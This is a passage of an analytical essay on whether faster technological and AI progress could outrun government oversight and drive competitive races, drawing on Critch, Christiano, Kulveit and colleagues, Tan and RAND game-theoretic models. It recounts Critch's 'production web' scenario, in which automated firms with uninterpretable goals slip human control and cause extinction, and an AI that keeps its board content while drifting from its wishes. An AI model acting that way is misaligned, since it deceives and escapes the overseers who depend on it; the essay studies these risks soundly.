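Both models are analogies for a society. Haskovec's paper is pure mathematics, and Ashwin and colleagues write about the climate. *Rate-induced tipping in complex high-dimensional ecological networks* (2023) mentions that researchers have applied the idea to a competitive economy, but this doesn't establish that real economies have a critical rate, let alone what it is. Nobody knows the values of k, τ or μ for a country. A society also has many errors and many people correcting them, and those people can look ahead, as an experienced sailor does when straightening the rudder before the boat has finished turning.

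The models show that speed alone can destabilise a system that would be safe at any slower pace. We can't tell from them whether 5% or 30% growth would destabilise a society, and even a destabilised society might recover.

### How institutions could fall behind

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* applies the worry to institutions. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "grand challenges" for developments that can greatly raise or lower the value of present and future life, depending on how people handle them. Their list includes AI systems that seize control, cheap biological weapons, swarms of insect-sized drones, and rulers who no longer need human soldiers or officials. It also includes questions with no obvious wrongdoer, such as who may claim resources in space and whether digital minds should have rights.

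Humanity might face all of these eventually at any pace. But if a century of technology arrives in a decade, they come in quick succession, and governments can't learn from one before the next begins. If the last century were compressed tenfold, as the paper imagines, about 200 days would separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic test. The world would then have less than eight months to set up the United Nations, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union.

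MacAskill and Moorhouse think such a decade would significantly raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe (the hazard rate) for many years. This would not necessarily raise the cumulative risk.

Delays can grow even before cases arrive faster than an institution can handle them. Suppose an agency can decide 12 cases a year on average, and that cases arrive at random and vary in difficulty. In the standard model of a queue, if n cases arrive each year, a case takes 1/(12 − n) years on average from arrival to decision. That is two months with 6 cases a year and a full year with 11. With 12 or more, the backlog grows without limit. Faster change could therefore lengthen the delay τ as well as raise k, so their product would grow faster than the pace of change.

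Drug approval might be an example. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, notes that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European system. He expects AI to produce many more candidate drugs and thinks they would overload the system unless regulators reform it. The harm would be delays to useful medicines, including some that could help against biological weapons.

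For AI itself, Amodei worries more that governments will miss the dangers. The essay compares lawmakers to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Congress can take several years to pass one law, while AI models went in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies.

Part of this delay comes from uncertainty. Amodei argues that detailed AI laws in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the most important risks, because nobody yet knew what form they would take. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that people can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Acceleration makes the dilemma worse by shortening the time between the first clear evidence of a danger and when it becomes serious. If that period shrinks from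 ten years to two and a law takes three, even a legislature that reacts immediately will be late.

Amodei has a commercial interest in which rules governments adopt. But the essay calls for binding tests of the most capable models and for government power to block their release, which would also restrict Anthropic.

Cunningham and colleagues raise similar concerns from economics. They think it plausible that faster transitions do more harm. Their example is the China Shock, the sudden growth of Chinese imports that put many American factory workers out of work. The same job losses spread over thirty years might have done less damage, since more workers could have retired or trained for something else. They also expect regulators, courts and democratic procedures to lag behind rapidly improving AI. Political elites could use a temporary rise in their power to capture institutions before anyone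 stopped them, and developers would have less time to add safeguards. These are informed guesses, because the paper's model doesn't estimate any of these effects.

The paper also reports evidence that institutions aren't always slow. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A town can refuse a building permit much faster than Congress can write a law on AI, but refusing a permit is only a crude way to control what AI does.

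### Could oversight speed up as well?

One reply is that the technology that speeds everything up can also speed up oversight. Sandberg gives this argument considerable support. When a control system becomes fast enough, a previously unmanageable system can suddenly become stable. In Japan, earthquake detectors now stop trains before the shaking reaches them, because detection, transmission and braking together are now faster than the earthquake wave.

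Automated safeguards work well when designers know what to look for and can measure it. A good trigger goes off in every dangerous case but not in too many harmless ones. One that misses dangerous cases creates a false sense of security. Market circuit breakers, for instance, stop only the events their designers described in advance. An automatic check on AI systems might likewise catch every known way of stealing data and miss a new one.

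Automation also puts pressure on the people it is meant to assist. Sandberg describes drone pilots as the slowest part of an increasingly fast system. They need time to make morally responsible decisions, but they get blamed both for being slow and for wrongful attacks. If an organisation judges its overseers by speed, they will tend to approve decisions without properly checking them.

AI advice could help with problems that nobody anticipated. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI systems to check claims, forecast the effects of policies and help negotiators find agreements. They cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. The result is encouraging, but correcting a false belief about a settled question is easier than advising a minister on a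 new weapon.

Good advice may also come too late or go unused. An AI system capable enough to help someone seize power could exist before one capable enough to prevent it. Officials may distrust the advice, or choose an adviser that flatters them. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted that in 2025, American and British civil servants in sensitive jobs couldn't easily use the best models available to the public. Even when advice is excellent, people need time to consider it and must work to official timetables, and a treaty between rivals might still take years.

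When the danger comes from AI itself, AI advisers may share the faults of the systems they are supposed to help control. Using more of them would then speed up decisions without making them safer. Governments would need an independent way to check the advice, and this might be as slow as the oversight they had hoped to replace.

Rules agreed in advance avoid some of these problems, since the slow discussion happens before the emergency. Sandberg calls such prepared responses "cached" actions and thinks they could matter when there is time to act but not to deliberate at length. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a clear sign that an explosion in AI progress has begun, such as AI automating half the work of machine-learning researchers. A government could plan to start extra inspections or emergency talks when that sign appears.

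But people would have to agree that the sign had appeared. It is still uncertain whether the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled, so people would already disagree about whether a rule triggered by a doubling had taken effect.

Rules written in advance can also cover the wrong things. According to Amodei, Anthropic has found several times that fixed lists of safety requirements work badly. Items that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. A company can revise its own policy fairly quickly, but a legislature would find that much harder.

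The reply therefore works for familiar dangers with measurable signs, for which τ could shrink from years to seconds. It is much weaker for new dangers, which a general acceleration would produce more of. A wide speed gap could be avoided, but only with preparation that competing firms and governments have little reason to do on their own.

### What government can hurry

Sandberg thinks governments can process information and make formal, well-defined decisions faster. But much of their work combines these tasks with others that are harder to speed up.

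| Task | What takes the time | What could go faster |
|---|---|---|
| Paying benefits or issuing routine permits | Checking documents against rules | Nearly everything |
| Monitoring a factory or data centre | Collecting and analysing records | Most of it, if the law allows constant access |
| Approving a drug | Reading evidence and waiting for patients to respond | The reading, and some trials that simulation can replace |
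| Passing a law | Drafting, hearings, bargaining and votes | The drafting, and some of the analysis |
| Trying a criminal case | Preparing evidence and hearing both sides | The preparation |
| Changing a constitution | Winning lasting consent | Very little |

In the lower rows, the delay itself is useful. Amodei acknowledges that legislation is slow "often for good reasons", since governments have grave powers and shouldn't use them hastily. People who lose a vote are more likely to accept the result if they had time to learn about the proposal, object to it and organise against it. Sweden's parliament has to approve a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between. The wait is meant to let voters intervene, so it would be just as useful if an AI system drafted the amendment in a second.

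Elections are hard to hurry for the same reason. If a century of technological progress took ten years, a four-year term would span forty years' worth, about as much as separates early home computers from modern AI, and voters would get only one chance to change their government in that time. Holding elections about every five months would restore the old ratio of elections to technological progress, but voters couldn't judge a government's results that quickly.

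Speeding up only the parts of government that are easy to speed up creates new dangers. Sandberg warns of "algocracy", government by opaque automated decisions that have little legitimacy. Because fast routines are visibly useful, officials may come to prefer them to slower procedures that require judgement. The balance between branches of government could also shift, because police and ministries do a lot of work that computers can speed up, while courts and parliaments depend more on argument and consent. Sandberg thinks this has already happened with surveillance, where the state's abilities have grown much faster than the institutions that oversee them. A faster government could therefore keep up better with technology but become more distant from its citizens.

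Governments can partly avoid this by acting quickly and deliberating afterwards. In floods and epidemics, many legislatures let ministers use emergency powers at once, but the powers lapse unless the legislature votes to renew them. A regulator could similarly halt the release of an AI model within hours and leave a court to examine the decision over several months, so people would still have time to object.

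This works for actions that someone can reverse. A halt that proves unnecessary wastes money and time, but the company can still release its model later. But once a company has published a model for anyone to download, a court that rules against the company months later can't recall the copies.

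## How could fast growth make a competitive race feed itself?

Competing firms and governments have a reason to hurry, and fast growth could strengthen it. Growth and competition would then speed each other up:

1. Growth speeds up.
2. Each month of delay becomes more expensive, because rivals grow more in that month.
3. Firms and states invest more in speed.
4. They cut out slow human steps, such as approvals, meetings and safety reviews.
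5. Output grows faster still, which raises the price of delay again.

A loop like this doesn't have to run out of control. Suppose growth rises by one percentage point for some outside reason, and competition responds by adding another m points. Those m points lead to a further m² points, and so on. If m is below 1, the total rise is

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1 / (1 − m)

If m is 0.3, the first point grows into about 1.4 points, and if m is 0.9, it grows into 10. If m is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and growth keeps accelerating until something outside the loop stops it. Nobody has measured m. It depends on every step in the loop, so if one step fails completely, m is zero and competition adds nothing to the initial growth.

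### The price of a pause

Suppose two economies are the same size and one stops growing for T years. If the other grows at a steady annual rate g, it ends up (1 + g)^T times as large as the one that paused.

| Rival's growth | Rival's relative size after a one-year pause | Pause that puts the rival 10% ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 1.02 times | 4.8 years |
| 30% a year | 1.3 times | 4.4 months |
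| Doubles every year | 2 times | 50 days |
| Doubles every quarter | 16 times | 13 days |

At today's growth rates, if a country's economy stopped growing, a rival with an economy of the same size would take nearly five years to get 10% ahead. If the rival's economy doubled every quarter, it would take less than two weeks.

Few countries would stop completely, but when growth is faster, even ordinary caution puts a country further behind its rival. Suppose two countries' economies start at the same size, and safety checks reduce one country's growth rate by a sixth. If its rival grows at 2% a year, the cautious country grows at 1.67%, and the rival's economy is only 3% larger after ten years. If the rival grows at 30%, the cautious country grows at 25%, and the rival's economy is 48% larger after ten years.

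Once the country grows as fast as its rival again, its economy stops shrinking relative to the rival's. Whether it can live with the remaining gap depends on what the two are competing for. A company half the size of its rival may still make a good profit, but a country half as strong as a hostile neighbour may have to give in to threats. A country also needs time to turn economic size into military strength. Armies benefited from electricity and computers only gradually, and largely through civilian industry.

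### When growth rises with size

The gap can widen without any pause if larger economies grow faster. A simple equation for this is

dY/dt = 0.1 × Y²

where Y is the size of the economy. Its growth rate is 0.1 × Y, which is 10% a year at size 1 and 20% at size 2. An economy that starts at size Y₀ has, after t years, the size

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − 0.1 × Y₀ × t)

Let one country start at 1 and another at 1.1.

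| Years | Follower | Leader | Leader's relative size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 times |
| 4 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.2 times |
| 8 | 5 | 9.2 | 1.8 times |
| 9 | 10 | 110 | 11 times |

If both countries had grown at a steady 10%, the leader would have stayed 1.1 times as large as the follower. With growth that rises with size, it is 11 times as large after nine years, although neither country made a mistake. The follower always reaches each size about 11 months after the leader, but as growth speeds up, that same delay produces a larger gap in size.

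Soon after year nine, the leader's size becomes infinite, which can't happen in reality. Genewein and colleagues call this pattern hyperbolic growth and note that in finite systems frictions usually slow it long before that point, so the curve becomes S-shaped. A limit would also let the follower catch up. If both countries had to stop at size 20, the leader would get there after 8.6 years and the follower after 9.5, when they would be equal again. The lead would matter if the leader could make it permanent before the follower caught up, for example by disarming the follower, or if fear of this made both sides reckless.

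The equation also leaves out imitation, trade and technology transfer, all of which would narrow the gap. Followers read the leader's research, hire its engineers and buy its machines. If both countries could use everything either discovered, their growth rates would depend on their combined size, so they would grow equally fast and the lead would stay at 10%. Real rivals are somewhere between these extremes. But a leader that fears its rivals has a reason to keep research secret and restrict exports, so a race could weaken these limits on the leader's advantage.

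It is also uncertain whether growth rises with size at all. The estimate by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that progress in AI research can't yet keep accelerating without more people or chips.

### Why speed makes human steps expensive

Amdahl's law also shows how much a company gains by removing the slow parts of a job. Suppose a job takes ten weeks, including one week of human safety review. If AI speeds up everything except the review, the review takes up a larger share of the total time, so skipping it shortens the job by a larger proportion.

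| Speed-up of the other work | Total time with the review | Total time without it | Gain from dropping the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 weeks | 9 weeks | 1.1 times as fast |
| 10 times | 1.9 weeks | 6.3 days | 2.1 times as fast |
| 100 times | 1.1 weeks | 15 hours | 12 times as fast |

The review takes a week in every row and catches the same faults. At first, the company would gain little by dropping it. Once the other work is a hundred times as fast, the review takes up nearly all the total time. A sensible company would still keep the review if the faults would harm the company more than the delay would, but might drop it if they would mostly harm other people.

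In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect such competitive pressure to affect most of the economy. They think companies that insist on strict human oversight would lose to companies that let AI systems decide on investments and suppliers. AI has advantages besides speed. A company can run as many copies of a trained system as its computers allow, whereas a human expert needs years of training. Employers also owe people minimum wages, safe conditions and social security contributions, but owe AI systems almost nothing comparable.

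People may stop learning a skill before AI can replace it. Suppose a medical specialist needs ten years of training, and students expect AI to be able to do the job within eight. Few will start, so hospitals will run short of specialists and have to automate, even if the AI turns out worse than expected. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. It would also make automation hard to reverse, because too few people would still know how to do the work.

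Kulveit and colleagues' larger worry is that institutions will stop serving people they no longer need. People have some control over governments and companies as voters and consumers, but also because governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might similarly ignore its voters. The companies could spend part of their profits on lobbying for further automation, which would bring them more profit. If the state then supported everyone who had lost their income, citizens would be relying on a government that no longer needed them.

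Humanity could permanently lose its influence in this way without any AI system trying to seize power. Kulveit and colleagues count this loss as an existential catastrophe and argue that even gradual progress would be enough to cause it. Fast growth would make it harder to respond. Societies have slowly learned to recognise spam and online propaganda, for example, but AI could produce new forms of manipulation faster than people learn to resist them.

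*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that we have no reason to worry about AI wanting to enslave or exterminate humanity. Evolution gave humans and other social animals a drive to dominate, whereas people select AI systems for being useful, which tends to make the systems submissive. But the race can feed itself even if AI is obedient, because a system that lets a company skip its safety reviews is very useful to that company.

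### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how competition of this kind could end in extinction. In his scenario, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language skills with planning, and software companies use it to build assistants for managers. Managers soon find that the software can run their teams almost by itself and even settle personal conflicts. It spreads through nearly every industry and replaces some chief executives. Companies that leave decisions to people fall behind, so they have to automate too.

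The most automated companies negotiate faster and close more deals. Those in materials, construction, property and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another and with factories where robots can build almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. One of them adapts the software to do engineering, including work on the software itself. Within a few years, machines replace nearly all the human staff, who leave with generous retirement packages.

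Each company now aims, roughly speaking, to produce as much as possible. Its actual goals are encoded in a huge set of numbers that the software's training produced and nobody can interpret. People are happy at first because goods are plentiful and very cheap. The companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators lose the payment records they relied on. Board members can't tell whether the companies still serve humanity or only keep it content. Lawsuits fail because courts applying competition law look for harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well.

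Eventually everyone agrees that the companies are a danger to human survival. By then the companies' facilities are well defended, and people depend on the companies for basic needs. The companies no longer have to please anyone. They use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and finally oxygen, all of which machines can do without, and humanity dies out.

In one of Critch's variations, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate and keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports. Some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or lose importance, and by the time people want to shut the companies down, doing so would mean civil war. A much faster version begins with automated trading organisations that anyone can set up. Within five months, these organisations do business with almost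 every major company, and early in the second year they start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories.

All the versions end the same way. Critch calls this kind of process robust and agent-agnostic, meaning that it tends towards the same result whoever carries out each step. Critch's analogy is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and if one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. In the production web, competition keeps the economy moving towards the same result by rewarding faster producers and eliminating slower ones, including humans.

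If this is right, making one company or AI system safe wouldn't be enough, because another would take its place. Critch recommends both working on the AI systems and reducing the competitive pressure. Critch also thinks it is sometimes easier to change the whole group's direction than to stop one member. Such processes can also be good. For example, companies could compete to supply better regulation.

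The stories show the idea is coherent, but they aren't evidence that it is likely. Critch also argues that these processes can arise at any speed, so the production web is a more direct reason to worry about competition than about acceleration.

### Would firms that serve their owners do harm?

In the comments on Critch's post, Paul Christiano asked why the companies would stop serving their owners. He argued that a company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders would also automate fully, join the production web and produce as efficiently as its rivals. Competition explains why such a company would produce and reinvest a great deal, but not why its shareholders would never receive the proceeds. It also doesn't explain why a faithful AI would secure electricity for factories but neglect food and oxygen for people. Christiano concluded that the AI in the story must be failing to do what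 its owners want, and that the most direct solution is to fix the AI.

Christiano also thought that looking after people costs too little to decide a competition. Suppose most investors save 99% of their income and one saves 95%. Christiano estimated that this investor's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to saving, the share falls by about a third. In either case, the investor ends up thousands of times richer than before.

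Critch answered that an AI can serve its owners more or less well, and that competition can gradually make it serve them worse. At first, an automated chief executive regularly meets the board to check that its decisions match what the board wants. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board accepts this to keep up with competitors. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement, and competition law makes it harder for them to try.

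Christiano wasn't persuaded. He thinks an AI that keeps its board content while moving further from what the board really wants is a central example of the failure that alignment research is meant to prevent.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether human control takes money or time. Setting aside 5% of income for people takes the same small share of each doubling, however fast growth is. But a meeting that holds up a company for a week puts it further behind when growth is faster. If the company loses one week each quarter and its rival doesn't, then after a year the rival is only 0.15% ahead if growth is 2% a year, but 24% ahead if the rival doubles every quarter.

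Christiano's objection therefore works well if AI systems can remain faithful without frequent checks. If they can't, Critch's boards have a strong reason to skip the checks, which grows stronger as growth accelerates. The objection also applies only to shareholders' interests, and a company can serve its owners perfectly while poisoning other people's water.

Governments could prevent that kind of harm. Another commenter argued that a few major powers could force companies to slow down, and would do so once honest AI advisers warned their leaders that everyone was about to die. Critch was less confident and estimated a 10% or greater chance that rival cultures would give up control of their technology step by step until humanity died out this century.

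### Competition between states

Allan Dafoe, who works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, has a more general theory of how competition shapes technology. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he described an old dispute among scholars. Those who study individual inventions usually conclude that people choose their technologies, while those who study centuries of history see long trends that nobody seems to control.

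Dafoe argues that new technology makes changes possible, and military and economic competition forces communities to adopt them, a view called military-economic adaptationism. A community can live as it likes for a while, but it needs resources and has to survive its neighbours. If one group adopts a technology that makes it richer or stronger, the others must eventually copy it or lose resources to that group.

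The main example is Japan, whose Tokugawa rulers brought gunsmiths together and paid them not to make guns. Japan never lost guns entirely, but for about two centuries it stayed feudal and its rulers largely ignored foreign weapons. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated their cannons and promised to return with more. After about 15 years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

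Japan could stay isolated for so long partly because it was an island, but slow growth abroad probably helped too. A rival that grows by 0.1% a year is 1.2 times larger after 200 years, while one that grows by 2% a year is 52 times larger. Isolation that once lasted for centuries might become unsafe within decades or years if the rest of the world grew much faster.

Competition can also matter without a war or an invasion, because governments imagine losing a war and reform before it happens. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that competition among states makes leaders more willing to pass policies that speed up the adoption of technology, because they want to avoid attack or coercion. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressure to make states hand more of their defence and administration to AI.

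Historians can't easily test how much such fears matter. A government that modernises its army may be responding to a real threat, or its leaders may admire military greatness. Dafoe accepts that most cases are less clear than Japan's and that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, though arguments about national security still influence domestic politics.

Critch offers a more extreme example, a "flash war". Two countries build systems that monitor each other's weapons and automatically retaliate against an attack. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. Putting people in charge of the response doesn't help if they have orders to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack. A slower war could be just as destructive, but Critch notes that it would give others more chances to make peace.

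### Do modern societies have to keep speeding up?

Most discussions of technological acceleration connect it with economic and military competition. Bart Zantvoort points out that the German sociologist Hartmut Rosa takes a broader view. In *Appropriation, Activation and Acceleration* (2017), Rosa, Dörre and Lessenich call a society modern if it needs growth, better technology and constant innovation just to keep its institutions as they are. They call this dynamic stabilisation and compare capitalism to a bicycle, which is steady at speed but easily falls over when it slows down.

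When companies stop expanding and innovating, some close and people lose their jobs. The government then collects less tax and spends more on support, and if the budget shortfall lasts, voters may lose faith in the political system. Rosa and colleagues saw all of this in the Greek crisis of the 2010s.

Arithmetic supports part of the argument. If output per worker rises by 2% a year but total output stays the same, employers need 18% fewer workers after ten years. If output per worker rises by 30% a year, they need 93% fewer. Faster technological progress therefore increases the growth a society needs to keep everyone in work. People could work shorter hours instead, but most benefits and pension systems would have to change. If AI could also do the new jobs, even rapid growth wouldn't keep people employed.

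Rosa also tries to explain why people feel short of time when machines save them so much of it. In *What is Social Acceleration?*, he treats the faster pace of life as a separate kind of acceleration, alongside faster technology and faster social change. In the Ouishare interview *We have become too fast for nature*, he gives the example of writing ten letters a day in two hours. If email halves the time per message, ten messages take one hour, but if people start writing 40, they need four hours. Time becomes scarcer whenever the amount of activity grows faster than the speed of doing it.

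The evidence that institutions depend on acceleration is much weaker. Greece also had enormous debts and couldn't devalue its currency, so its crisis doesn't show what happens when an economy merely stops speeding up. Japan's economy has grown by an average of about 1% a year or less since the early 1990s, and its main institutions have survived.

Most of the argument also concerns growth, not acceleration. Rosa and colleagues do say that innovation must keep getting faster, and that the effort will eventually exhaust nature, democracy and people's mental health. They present the financial and ecological crises as signs of this, but these could have other causes. Their theory plausibly explains why governments would find it hard to stop growth, but it doesn't establish that governments must keep raising the growth rate.

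### How well supported is each step?

The steps of the loop have very different amounts of evidence behind them.

| Step | What supports it | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Faster growth makes delay more expensive | Arithmetic, if rivals keep growing and share little knowledge | That a smaller relative size is often ruinous |
| Rivals invest more in speed | Japan after 1853, and the response of states to foreign threats | How much investment rises when growth rises |
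| They remove slow human steps | High-frequency trading, and AI agents that finish research tasks unaided | That companies will give up important safety checks |
| Output grows faster | The recent acceleration of AI research at Anthropic | That the whole economy will speed up too |

The last step is the weakest, because competition could speed up AI research without producing a general acceleration.

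Cutting safety checks can also reduce growth. After the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, several countries cancelled planned reactors or stopped building new ones. A serious AI accident might likewise lead governments to restrict the whole industry, including its most careful companies. Such restrictions would make m smaller, provided people could recover from the accident.

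Researchers could start to estimate m by comparing similar companies that keep human approval with those that drop it. They would need to know whether dropping approval wins customers, whether rivals then drop it too, and how much of the saved time is later lost to accidents and repairs.

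## Why might nobody be able to leave the race?

Rivals can all see that a race is dangerous and still carry on, because each expects the others to. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example with nuclear weapons. Building them costs a country 1 unit, but a country that gets them first can take 2 units from its rival. If the rival doesn't build, building brings a gain of 1 instead of nothing. If the rival does build, building reduces the loss from 2 to 1. Each country is better off building whatever the other does, so both build and end up 1 unit poorer. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

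Racing might seem less attractive when it could cause a catastrophe that would hit everyone, since neither side wants that. The best-known early model of such a race is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagined teams that give up safety precautions to build the first powerful AI. They found that the danger can rise when there are more teams, when the teams are more hostile to each other, and when they know more about one another's progress. But as Abraham, Kavner and Moon point out in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), this model doesn't cover the incentives behind the teams' investment decisions. Later models address whether a rational country would race at all.

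### A loss that cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models the end of a race between two countries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do all the intellectual work that people do. Each country must decide whether to deploy its system or let the other go first. If the system works as intended, the winner takes nearly everything. If it doesn't, both countries suffer the same catastrophe, no matter which one deployed the system.

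Let V be the value of a system that works, p the probability that it does, and S the share of V that goes to the country that came second. Deploying costs I, and a catastrophe costs each country D. The expected payoffs are then

First to deploy: (1 − S) × p × V − (1 − p) × D − I

Second: S × p × V − (1 − p) × D

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − p) × D, is the same in both lines. When a country compares going first with going second, it subtracts one line from the other and D disappears. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

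Suppose the system has a 50% chance of working and otherwise causes a catastrophe, which lowers each country's payoff by 100. Deploying it lowers a country's payoff by 10, and the loser gets none of the prize. If the prize V is 60, the country that deploys expects to gain 30 from the prize, lose 50 to the risk of catastrophe and lose 10 from deploying, for a total of −30. The other country expects −50, so deploying is better than letting the rival deploy, even though both countries expect to lose. If a catastrophe lowered each payoff by 1,000 instead, the expected payoffs would be −480 and −500, and deploying first would still be better by 20.

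Tan contrasts the AGI race with a nuclear standoff, where a country that doesn't strike can expect to survive because its rival fears retaliation. Since only striking then risks the losses of a nuclear war, a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent. In the AGI race, a country that waits has no such protection.

### The suicide region

Going first beats going second once V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S) × p). But V must exceed (I + (1 − p) × D) / ((1 − S) × p) before the country that deploys expects to be better off than if nobody had deployed. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region. In this range, a country has a reason to deploy even though it expects to lose by doing so.

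Deployment is worthwhile for the two countries together only at a still higher value, because together they would lose 2D in a catastrophe. The other numbers in the table are the same as in the example.

| Loss to each country (D) | Going first beats going second above | The deployer expects to gain above | The two countries together gain above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 20 | 120 | 220 |
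| 1,000 | 20 | 1,020 | 2,020 |

A worse catastrophe leaves the first threshold where it was and raises the others, so the suicide region gets wider.

A country would deploy at a loss instead of waiting until V reaches 120 because the other country could deploy first. Suppose V is rising and country A plans to deploy at 120. Country B would do better to deploy at 119, since it would then expect to lose only 0.5 instead of 50. Expecting this, A would deploy at 118, and so on down to 20, where a country expects to lose 50 whether it goes first or second.

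The pressure grows if each country thinks its own system is safer. Going first then brings an extra benefit of D times the perceived difference in safety. If a country gives its own system a 50% chance of working and its rival's a 40% chance, the extra benefit is 10 when D is 100. That covers the cost of deployment, so the country would rather deploy an almost worthless system than let its rival go first. Tan finds this belief in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who can't all be right that theirs is the safest.

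Tan expects a limited AI disaster to have little effect on the race by itself, though many people hope it would make the competitors more cautious. Raising everyone's estimate of D doesn't change who gains by going first, and the disaster could even speed up the race if each country trusts itself more than its rival. But it could also make people doubt that their own systems work, which would lower p. Unlike D, p doesn't cancel out, so halving it in the example would double the first threshold from 20 to 40.

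### Making the deployer pay, or sharing the prize

One of the two remedies Tan proposes is private liability, a cost that falls only on the country or company that deploys an unsafe system. The deployer would deposit money in advance and forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. Charging the deployer only after a catastrophe would be useless, since there might be nobody left to collect. The liability has to be 2D to make the deployer wait until the two countries together would gain from deployment. In the example, a liability of 200 raises the first threshold from 20 to 220.

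Tan concedes that nobody could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe. A smaller liability would still help, since one of 50 would raise the threshold to 70. Tan thinks the rule is most useful for disasters that people would survive, where the cost is large but finite. Even then, a competitor might accept losing its deposit to gain dominance.

The other remedy is to share the prize. If the loser gets half, nobody gains by going first. When D is 100, giving the loser about 45% is enough to raise the threshold to 220. Tan suggests a windfall clause, an agreement made in advance to redistribute the profits from AGI.

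Both remedies are harder to apply to countries than to companies. A government can make a company deposit money, but no higher authority could make the United States or China do the same. A winner powerful enough to dominate its rival could also break its promise to share. The remedies would therefore work best if the winner's power stayed limited, but the race would be less intense in that case anyway.

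Tan also considers inspections. If they show that the rival is years away from AGI, the leader can take its time over safety. But near the end of the race, they might show a country that it is about to lose and lead it to rush out an unsafe system. Tan therefore recommends combining inspections with a shared prize.

### What the result depends on

Tan assumes that the loser gets almost nothing. Giving the loser a small share wouldn't change much. In the example, giving it a quarter of the prize only doubles the first threshold to 40. But the assumption also requires the winner to keep its lead, and a rival that can copy the technology within a year may lose little by coming second.

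The cancellation is exact only if the rival would deploy just as soon. In Tan's model, more time for safety research makes the system more likely to work. Suppose that letting the rival go first delays deployment by a year, and that p, the chance that the system works, rises from 50% to 60% in that time. The expected loss from a catastrophe then falls by a tenth of D. If D is 1,000, waiting reduces a country's expected loss by 100, far more than the 20 it would gain by going first when V is 60. If D is 100, waiting reduces the expected loss by only 10, so the country would still go first.

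Above all, Tan assumes that the rival is already racing and will continue. On that assumption, a country can't prevent the catastrophe by waiting, and its decision only affects which country causes it.

### When restraint can hold

Abraham and colleagues at the research organisation RAND model the decision two countries face before a race begins. Both choose at the same moment between a cautious path to AGI and an accelerated one that gives less attention to safety. One country is certain to reach AGI first. It receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same path, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x. If either country accelerates, both lose c, the expected harm from the extra danger.

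Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25%. One country's expected payoffs are then as follows.

| Choices | Extra danger costs 10 | Extra danger costs 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 60 | 60 |
| Only this country accelerates | 70 | 50 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 30 | 10 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 75%, which is worth 20. If the extra danger costs 10, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it costs 30, neither country wants to be the one that starts the race. In general, mutual restraint is stable if

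c > (0.5 − x) × (A − B)

The right-hand side is the first-mover advantage multiplied by how much accelerating improves a country's chance of getting it.

A large enough catastrophe now does deter acceleration, which seems to contradict Tan, but the race also remains stable. Once the rival accelerates, a country suffers the extra danger anyway, and it can raise its payoff from 10 to 30 by accelerating as well. The gain is 20 in both columns of the table because c cancels out, just as D does in Tan's model.

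The two models therefore imply the same response to a rival that is racing, but they differ in whether they assume the rival will race. Tan argues that the race between America and China is already under way, so a model of the choice to enter it no longer applies. Abraham and colleagues hold that countries can still choose restraint if they come to agree about the danger and can check what the other is doing.

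Neither paper calculates how confident a country would have to be in its rival's restraint, but the answer follows from the payoffs. In the RAND model, caution is the better choice if the probability that the rival is also cautious exceeds

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) / c

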